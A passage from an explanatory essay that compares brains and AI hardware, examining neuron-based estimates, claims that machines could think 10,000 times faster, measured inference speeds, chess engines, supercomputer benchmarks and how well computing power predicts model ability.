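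Neuron counts help explain this, and there is also more direct evidence that they matter. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey of birds in which species with more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, were more likely to come up with new behaviors. But a correlation doesn't show how much ability each additional neuron adds. *Apes, feathered apes and pigeons* (2017) reports that ravens have 17 times as many neurons in the pallium as pigeons, and no existing scale could show whether they are 17 times as intelligent.

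Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, also reject both absolute and relative brain size as guides to intelligence in mammals. They think intelligence tracks the brain's capacity to process information, and that the best fit comes from combining four factors: the number of neurons in the cortex, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and how fast signals travel along their fibers. More neurons can do more work at once, while short distances and fast fibers reduce signal delays between them. By this account, elephants are at a disadvantage because their neurons are widely spaced, while crows benefit from having tightly packed ones.

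This is the best biological support for the idea that processing power matters, and it makes sense of cases that size alone can't explain. It is less useful for estimating a whole brain's capacity from a retina's. An account with four factors can fit a ranking of a few species more easily than an account with one, and a ranking doesn't show how much weight each factor deserves. Evolution has also organized all these animals' brains for survival. Among them, extra capacity may well bring extra ability, but a computer with the same capacity wouldn't come with that organization.

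Even within one kind of brain, adding neurons may bring smaller and smaller gains. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian considers this very likely. Communication already uses four fifths of the energy in the human cortex, and connecting neurons becomes harder as a brain grows. A program that imitates only the retina omits most of the communication between regions, so an estimate that scales up its computing needs to the whole brain omits it too.

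Moravec had run into the same problem with computers. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. He arranged the work in half a dozen ways, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of them, compared with 20 MIPS from the computer on his desk.

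## From clock speed to speed of thought

Counting neurons or operations estimates how much the brain does in total. Another common comparison, of how quickly the individual parts act, gives machines a much larger lead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, write that transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can flip billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times per second. They conclude that even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, a machine could think at human quality 10,000 times faster than a person.

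### A thousand operations per spike

At one billion flips per second, the calculation is

10^9 flips per second ÷ 1,000 flips per spike = 10^6 spikes' worth of work per second

10^6 ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

A machine that thought at this speed would get through 10,000 hours of thinking, or about five years of full-time work, in one hour.

The figure of "1,000 transistor operations" is far too low if it counts every transistor flip. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, so 1,000 flips might not cover a single multiplication. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 floating-point operations each time a spike reaches a synapse, and one spike reaches thousands of synapses.

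The phrase can also mean 1,000 flips in series, with any number of transistors working side by side. Yudkowsky and Soares confirm this meaning in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website. They imagine hundreds of transistors that together represent how strongly one neuron is firing. For every spike, the transistors have to change state 1,000 times in a row, with each change depending on the one before.

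The difference matters because extra work takes extra time only if it can't happen in parallel. Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs to add up. That takes 1,023 additions, but a machine with enough adders can add the inputs in pairs, then add the 512 sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. With about a million inputs, it would need a thousand times as many adders but only 20 rounds. So if neurons are more complicated than the book assumes, a machine that imitates them may have to be much larger and use much more energy without being much slower.

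The neuron models that Carlsmith compared provide a rough check on the figure of 1,000. A floating-point operation takes around 8 clock ticks, and a neuron that fires 100 times per second has 10 milliseconds between spikes. Izhikevich's model needs 13 operations per millisecond, so simulating 10 milliseconds would take 1,040 ticks if no operations ran in parallel. On the same assumption, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which needs 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, would take 96,000 ticks, cutting the advantage from 10,000 to about 100. Some of these operations can run in parallel, but neither figure includes the time needed to send signals between neurons.

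The figure of 100 spikes per second is also open to question. The speed of a chain of neurons depends on how soon each one responds to its input, not on how often it fires. Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second would raise the book's ratio to about 6 million, but a neuron that rarely fires can still respond within a few milliseconds. A response time of 5 milliseconds gives a ratio of 5,000, and 1 millisecond gives 1,000. The book's figure is therefore at the high end of a reasonable range, if 1,000 flips in series are enough.

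Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the work of deciding whether a neuron should spike, though they would be surprised if that needed well over 1,000 transistor flips in series. They are using existing transistors to set a lower bound on the top speed physics allows for humanlike thinking, and they say they aren't predicting what it takes to simulate a neuron in full.

### Twenty milliseconds per token

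AI systems take far longer than a few clock ticks to do anything useful. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) worked out how long a language model needs to produce one token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model normally has to finish one before starting the next.

Erdil's example is the A100, an Nvidia graphics chip that many companies used for AI. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Reading a number from the fastest cache (a small memory on the chip) takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, in which a model combines its input with large tables of stored numbers. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

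A typical large model had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to happen one after the other. The time per token was therefore

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

or 50 tokens per second. During those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times.

Erdil pointed out that a chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so its throughput can be much higher. He thought discussions of machine thinking should focus on throughput, and that people who infer fast thinking from fast clocks ignore how AI programs run.

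His calculation shows that a billion ticks per second is nothing like a billion steps of thought. But 100 microseconds is how long a multiplication must take to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy, and a chip can multiply matrices in less time. At his minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second. A large model's matrices are too big to multiply that quickly on one chip, so the provider would have to split each matrix among many chips and leave much of their capacity unused.

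Whether to generate responses faster is largely a question of cost. SemiAnalysis's *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* describes a tradeoff between serving each user quickly and producing more tokens in total. A provider that groups many requests gets more work from each chip, but each user usually waits longer for each token. Smaller groups speed up individual responses but make them more expensive.

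### Speeds reached in 2025 and 2026

Many services still run at about the speed Erdil calculated. In May 2025, Microsoft's Azure service ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 54 tokens per second, according to a press release on Business Wire. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that produced up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as its Standard service (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). These figures imply that the Standard service also runs at about 54 tokens per second.

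The fastest services are far quicker. The table gives speeds for a single user and each model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| Date | Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Nvidia Blackwell graphics chips | 1,038 |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Cerebras | 2,522 |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Taalas | about 17,000 |
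| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, about a trillion | Cerebras | 981 |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured the speeds for Maverick, Kimi and Gemma. Digital Today reports that Kimi ran 23 times as fast on Cerebras's hardware as on the median service, which puts the median at about 43 tokens per second. The Gemma test sent one request at a time to a private service, so customers sharing the hardware might not get the same speed. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia reached 10,996 tokens per second with the same model in its own demonstration.

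Much of the improvement comes from spending less time moving data. A model's parameters usually sit in separate memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them repeatedly as the model generates text. Groq's chips keep the parameters in memory on the processor. Each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with 31 billion parameters needs around 62 of them.

Taalas goes further and builds the parameters into the circuits. Willison (2026) reports that its chip runs at 17,000 tokens per second. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that this is about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's graphics chips on the same model, but that each chip can run only one model. Anything beyond a small adjustment to the model requires a new chip.

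Moving data still limits the largest systems. According to Tom's Hardware's other *Hot Chips 2026* report, a group of 128 of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips has enough memory bandwidth to read a trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times per second, but actual performance is far lower.

Another technique, speculative decoding, reduces the number of serial steps. A small model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. If it keeps an average of four tokens per check, a large model that runs 250 times per second can produce 1,000 tokens per second. NVIDIA used this technique and other software changes to make Maverick four times as fast on eight Blackwell chips. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras also used it for Kimi.

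These results show that Erdil estimated the speed of an economical service, not the highest possible speed. The fastest services for large models are 15 to 50 times as fast as his 50 tokens per second. The Taalas chip produces a token in about 59 microseconds, less time than he allowed for a single matrix multiplication. Even for the chip's model, which has only 32 layers, his method would predict about 156 tokens per second, and the chip is more than 100 times as fast as that.

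GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second are about 560 words, roughly 200 times the speed of an audiobook narrator. For the Taalas chip, the ratio is nearly 5,000, which is close to the book's 10,000. But these ratios compare only output speed. The small model on the Taalas chip can do much less than Sol, and a model may have to write many words of reasoning before it answers.

Getting a finished answer can therefore take much longer than writing it. With a 10,000-token input, Cerebras's service took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token answer from Kimi. At 981 tokens per second, writing the answer takes about half a second. Most of the remaining time presumably went into reading the input and producing reasoning tokens that the user didn't need to see.

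### How much faster could machines become?

In a comment under Erdil's post, Max H argued that Erdil's objection applies to neurons too, since the time between two spikes isn't the time a useful thought takes. Erdil agreed and saw this as another reason not to compare the two rates. Max H still considered them useful, because they summarize a difference in how much power chips and brains use for their size:

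chip: 100 watts per square centimeter ÷ 0.1 centimeters thick = 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter

brain: 10 watts ÷ 1,000 cubic centimeters = 0.01 watts per cubic centimeter

On these figures, chips have 100,000 times the power density of brains. Max H later gave 10,000 as a reasonable rough estimate, the same as the book's ratio. Engineers often use extra power to run a circuit's clock faster, so Max H thinks anyone who worked out how to run the brain's computations on a chip could run them much faster.

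Power density is a less direct measure of speed than this suggests, because a chip may also use more energy for each operation. Erdil estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip matches the brain's computing power but draws 700 watts, 35 times what the brain uses. Dividing the 100,000-fold difference in power density by 35 gives a ratio of about 2,900. Even this ratio measures how much computing fits into a given volume rather than speed, because a chip can use its power to do more operations at once instead of doing each one sooner. The comparison still shows that brains run far below the power density that chips can handle, which makes a large speed advantage for machines plausible.

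*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, gives more direct reasons to expect faster machines. It starts with a 70-billion-parameter model that finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second. Gwern lists ways to speed this up, such as a more compact programming language, shorter reasoning, higher clock speeds and parameters built into the chip, and wouldn't be surprised if all of them together cut the time to about 10 milliseconds.

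Taalas has since shown how much building the parameters into the chip can achieve, at least with a small model. The 10-millisecond estimate is more speculative, because several of Gwern's suggestions shrink the model or skip steps, which could make the answers worse. Gwern suggests making up for some of the loss by running ten fast models in parallel and picking the best answer.

The size of the machine also limits its speed. An AI hardware engineer replied to Erdil that a machine could have a separate multiplier for every connection in a neural network. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100. The engineer thought such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain.

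Erdil answered that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometers. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so one clock for the whole chip couldn't tick faster than about 300,000 times per second. The engineer had put the brain at 1,000 steps per second, so the machine would be about 300 times as fast, not a million. The engineer replied that the machine would consist of thousands of smaller chips, each with its own clock. That would let each chip run faster, but signals between chips would still take time.

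Brains have the same problem, and their signals are much slower. Even fast nerve fibers carry signals at only about 100 meters per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimeters of brain. An electrical signal traveling at half the speed of light crosses a 300-meter data center, which is 2,000 times as wide, in 2 microseconds, or about 1/750 of the time.

### Why a calculator doesn't think faster than a language model

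Erdil's other main objection is that speed depends on the quality of the work. A person typing quickly writes about one word per second, and Erdil estimated that a language model wrote about 20. He also estimated that computers multiply whole numbers at least 10 billion times faster than people. He considers GPT-4 a faster thinker than GPT-3.5 on difficult tasks, although GPT-3.5 takes less time per token. If quality didn't count, GPT-3.5 would be the faster thinker, and a calculator would also think faster than GPT-4.

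Companies that sell AI hardware describe the same conflict. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, writes that models get slower as they become larger and more capable, but presents Ultrafast as a way to avoid this tradeoff. Customers who can pay for faster hardware can avoid it, since the same model can then respond up to 14 times as fast. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports a similar gain from graphics chips, with a speedup of up to eight times for OpenAI's later model. But on the same hardware, a smaller model is still usually faster than a larger one.

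Another commenter proposed comparing speeds only on tasks that both systems can do, preferably the hardest of them. By this standard, the calculator is faster than GPT-4 at arithmetic, but the two can't be compared on writing essays because the calculator can't write them. The commenter estimated that the language models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people at tasks both could do. Erdil was willing to call an AI faster at particular tasks, but he objected to a general claim about thinking speed because people use it to predict that AI will speed up history.

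The commenter's definition is more useful, but it means speed can't be evidence of ability. For tasks that AI already does as well as people, timing the AI measures its speed better than any comparison of transistors with neurons.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their argument has the same gap. The ratio of 10,000 is an estimate of how fast a brainlike algorithm might run, not of when anyone will find one. They expect computers to outpace people soon after someone works out how to make the machines do the right kind of computation. Erdil recalls that Yudkowsky made a similar argument years earlier in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, saying that processors lacked only the brain's algorithm.

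A different algorithm might need many more serial steps to reach human quality, which would use up some of the hardware's advantage. Suppose a person solves a problem in one minute, while a model first has to write 45,000 tokens of reasoning. At 750 tokens per second, the model also takes one minute. Erdil gives a real example from chess, where ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best human players only with far more time per move.

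None of this rules out what Yudkowsky and Soares say is physically possible. A machine that uses a slow algorithm today may later use a better one or run on faster chips. But the speed of current chips doesn't prove their estimate right, because no current system runs the algorithm it describes.

### The hundred-step limit

The slowness of neurons does support a firm conclusion about how the brain works. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to act, yet people complete complex tasks, such as recognizing a picture and responding to it, in a few hundred milliseconds. With 5 milliseconds per step and half a second for the response, there is time for only

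0.5 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds = 100 steps

AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks. The brain can't be running such a program one step at a time, so it must do a lot of work in parallel at each step. Feldman and Ballard used this to argue for models made of many simple connected units, forerunners of today's neural networks.

This argument works without a conversion factor or an exact speed for neurons. Even if each step took only 1 millisecond, there would be time for 500 steps, far fewer than a million. The engineer who replied to Erdil made a similar calculation for a response that takes 300 milliseconds. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to reach a limb and a few more to travel from the eye to the visual cortex, which leaves time for just under 200 steps of 1 millisecond each.

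The 100-step limit applies only to quick responses. Someone who thinks for a minute has time for 12,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and can build each thought on the one before. The limit also doesn't measure how capable a brain is. A mouse also has slow neurons and quick responses, so its brain must work in parallel too. A computer that did its work in 100 highly parallel steps would share this feature with both brains, but it might be as capable as a human, a mouse, or neither.

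The limit weakens one of Erdil's conclusions. He calculated that a computer with the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s could run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and wrote that there was no meaningful sense in which those models thought faster than people. But his calculation measures throughput. If a network of neurons took 5 milliseconds for each of a model's 200 sequential multiplications, it would need one second per token. It might work on many texts at once, but on a single text, a chip producing 50 tokens per second would be 50 times as fast.

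## Whether more operations per second mean better performance

A chip can produce text many times faster than a network of slow neurons running the same model, but the extra speed does not make the text better. Whether a higher rate means greater ability is hard to test on brains, because nobody agrees on how many operations per second a brain performs. With machines, people can measure both rate and performance and see how well the first predicts the second.

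### Chess programs that searched fewer positions

In 1997 Deep Blue, the machine Moravec used to check his estimate for the brain, beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5. IBM said it examined 200 million chess positions per second, and its designers later reported an average of 126 million during the match. Kasparov could consider perhaps three per second. A year earlier he had won 4–2 against a version about half as fast. The extra speed probably helped, but the designers had also rebuilt the chess chips to recognize over 8,000 features of a position instead of about 6,400. We can't tell from the two matches how much each change contributed.

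Twenty years later, a program beat one that searched far more positions per second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between DeepMind's program AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, 875 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual time limit of one minute per move. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match under normal time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

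AlphaZero did far more computation on each position than Stockfish. Stockfish scored positions with handwritten rules, while AlphaZero ran each one through a large neural network that estimated who was winning and which moves were worth examining. AlphaZero used four of Google's AI chips, each with a peak of about 92 trillion simple operations per second, so it could perform up to 4.6 billion operations per position. If each of Stockfish's 64 parallel threads ran at 3 billion clock ticks per second, it used about 2,700 ticks per position.

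AlphaZero therefore searched fewer positions per second than its opponent but did far more arithmetic per second. Training its network beforehand had also taken some 5,000 chips, which were used to play 44 million practice games in nine hours. So the match is poor evidence that computing power doesn't matter. It does show that a position searched by one program isn't equivalent to a position searched by another, and such equivalence is the first of the three conditions for scaling a rate.

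Chess engines have since combined the two designs. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors. The program then typically searched about 60% as many positions per second, but it gained more than 80 rating points, enough to score about 61% against the previous version. Later versions kept the fast search and dropped the handwritten rules.

### The same supercomputers on two tests

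A computer's FLOP/s depends on the problem it is working on, although FLOP/s seems a safer unit than chess positions because an addition is the same on any machine. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by Linpack, a test in which they solve a huge set of equations. It also reports results from HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), which uses a different kind of equations. One petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

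| Machine | Linpack (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

The HPCG scores come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), published in June. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives the November Linpack scores for the first four machines, and IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) gives Fugaku's. The ten leading machines did not change between the two lists.

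Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, but Fugaku is almost three times as fast as Aurora on HPCG. Which of two machines is faster can therefore depend on the workload, even though both tests count the same operations.

The difference comes from memory. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the TOP500 list* explains that Linpack measures peak calculating speed, while HPCG also tests how quickly a machine can move data. In Linpack, every equation involves every unknown, so n equations form a table of n² numbers. Solving them takes about (2/3)n³ operations, which for a million equations is about 670,000 for each number in the table. The processor can therefore do many operations on each block of numbers before it needs the next one.

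In HPCG each equation involves at most 27 unknowns, however many equations there are. On each pass through the table, the processor fetches a number, multiplies it once, adds the result to a running total and moves on. The number takes up 8 bytes and a note of its position usually takes another 4, so the processor has to fetch 12 bytes for every two operations. Suppose a chip can perform 60 trillion operations per second and fetch 5 trillion bytes per second. The memory can then supply

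5 trillion ÷ 12 × 2 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

which is 1.4% of what the chip could do. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would double its peak and leave this figure where it was. Fugaku does relatively well because its processors have fast memory for the amount of arithmetic they can do.

The ranking also changes with the precision of the arithmetic. LineShine comes first on Linpack and HPCG but only fourth on a test that allows less precise arithmetic, which many AI chips do very quickly. According to IT-Online, LineShine runs that test only 3.6 times as fast as Linpack because it has no chips designed for such work.

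A laboratory whose problems resemble Linpack should still buy the machine with the highest Linpack score. But nobody knows which of these workloads, if any, human thinking resembles.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Comparing small and large versions of one design removes most of these complications. The best-studied case is the language model. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers score it by its loss, which is the average of

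−ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0. At 50%, its loss would be 0.69.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, the amount of data and the number of parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their charts. For computing power, with the other two growing to match, their result was roughly

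L = k × C^−0.05

where L is the loss, C is the number of operations used in training, and k is a constant. Multiplying C by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 5% to 6.9%. Another factor of 10 brings the loss to 2.38 and the probability to 9.2%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. Someone who assumed linear scaling would expect to halve it with twice as much.

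The loss can't fall all the way to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that includes a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The computing power needed is about 6 × N × D. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the computing power, divided equally between a larger model and more data, brings it to 1.86. The next factor of 10 brings it to 1.81, and each further one buys less.

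Other fields show a similar pattern. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who makes the same claim about AI in general. He says a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and a machine with 10,000 times the resources would be only four of these steps ahead rather than 10,000 times as intelligent.

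How steep the diminishing returns look, however, depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a chess program gains 200 rating points with every tenfold increase in computing power. On the standard rating scale, it would score 76% against its original version after one increase, 91% after two and 97% after three. Its rating would rise by the same amount each time, while its score would rise by less each time. But the ratio of points won to points lost would rise by more each time, from 3.2 to 10 to 32.

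General ability doesn't even have a standard rating, which is why Notes from the Circus rejects Altman's claim. According to the forum post *General capability and capabilities generally*, the usual measures of AI progress, including loss, don't provide one. If a model's chance of beating someone on a math test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, the model hasn't necessarily gained one unit of mathematical ability at each step.

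### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity, the measure used in the post, is another name for the loss defined above. OpenAI measures it on its own private code, which is much easier to predict than ordinary text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model. This means the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 40% to 47%.

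The fall in loss sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old pace, but takes one year at the new pace.

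Under a power law with steadily growing computing power, the loss would instead fall a little less each year, so something else must have changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the research. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks we should first consider the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and caught up on computing power all at once.

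The earlier data fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than GPT-4's, though the models were almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible flaw in the measurement, which is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't easily explain a drop that began in 2026.

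The new figures don't overturn the scaling laws, which describe what happens when people add computing power without changing the method. OpenAI's curve shows loss by release date for models that differ in design and data as well as computing power, so it can't show how much of the fall in loss came from computing power. METR had more evidence, having spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before. Anthropic was using more computing power, but METR ruled that out as the cause of the speedup. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

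### How well computing power predicts progress

Operations per second can still matter, because the examples from chess and supercomputers compare different kinds of machines. Within one family of methods, computing power has been one of the most reliable predictors of performance in AI.

The power law that Kaplan and colleagues found held over a more than millionfold range. OpenAI relied on this kind of regularity when it built GPT-4. It trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and extended their curve to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's private code. The prediction, made before training had finished, was accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve.

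The pattern also holds outside language models. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in the five fields they studied. Diminishing returns are consistent with this pattern, since a curve that flattens can still be predictable. Even AlphaZero can count as evidence for computing power, because its network learned from millions of games that only a very large computer could have played in so short a time. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton generalized from such cases, arguing that over 70 years, general methods that use more computing have repeatedly overtaken programs built on human expertise.

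OpenAI also argues that new abilities follow from lower loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

This is strong evidence that operations per second help predict performance once the architecture is fixed. If a company trains the same kind of model with ten times the computing power, people should expect it to be better, and can estimate roughly how much lower its loss will be because they have measured how loss falls with computing power in smaller models of that kind. Brains and language models don't belong to one such family, so there is no shared curve to extend from one to the other. Someone defending the brain comparison can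 use the general idea that more computing helps, but can't use the slope measured in language models to estimate how much.

Even within a family, knowing a model's loss is different from knowing its abilities. Pachocki writes that nobody could have been sure in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and expects that those that appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 may be ones nobody is testing for yet.

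Models with the same loss can also differ a great deal. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI on behalf of Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

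| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. It also came from one of the two largest pretraining runs publicly known in May 2025. That month, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that neither of the resulting models seemed all that much better than models trained with far less computing power, though it added that GPT-4.5 was better in many respects and had probably not had effective reinforcement learning.

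Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, as does the long written reasoning that o1 and o3 produce before they answer. A measure that included both might predict ability better than pretraining compute alone. But using it would require deciding how much weight to give an operation at each stage, much like deciding how many operations a spike is equivalent to.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss began to fall faster while broad capability indexes stayed on their earlier trend. METR has proposed that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so the same improvement in prediction helps some models more than others (summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

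### Abilities that don't improve together

A single capability score averages components that can change at different rates. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures of progress sped up about when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, kept improving at a constant rate. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions.

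Some of the clearest evidence comes from questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions in 20 categories. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The first question in each group had to be simple to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to have failed it in four attempts.

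The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. Almost every model could solve nearly every group at least some of the time, so a model can have an ability without applying it reliably. Because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, these percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

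Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also let models use more computation to reason before answering, which helped considerably on text and symbols and far less on pictures. So the same increase in operations improves different abilities by different amounts, even within one model. When the test appeared, several models still miscounted mugs, although AI had already helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

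These weaknesses may not last. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. But improving a model's perception is different from giving it more computation when it answers. Suppose a model counts the mugs correctly on 60% of its tries and gives the same wrong number on the rest. If the tries are independent, the most common answer from 101 runs will be right about 98% of the time. If the model counts correctly on only 40% of its tries, the most common answer will be right only about 2% of the time, so running the model faster would usually produce the wrong answer sooner.

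## Whether doing tasks faster means being able to do more

A manager can compare a machine with an employee by timing how long each takes to finish the same task, without deciding how many computer operations equal one neural spike. If the employee takes k times as long, the machine is k times as fast at that task. Whether it is also k times as able, or can replace k workers, as people often claim, depends on how good its work is and what else the employee does.

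### Every task has its own ratio

A commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* wrote that AI does every task it has mastered "far far faster" than people. Erdil objected that this grouped together very different speed ratios, such as his 2024 estimates of at least 10 billion for multiplying whole numbers and about 20 for writing text.

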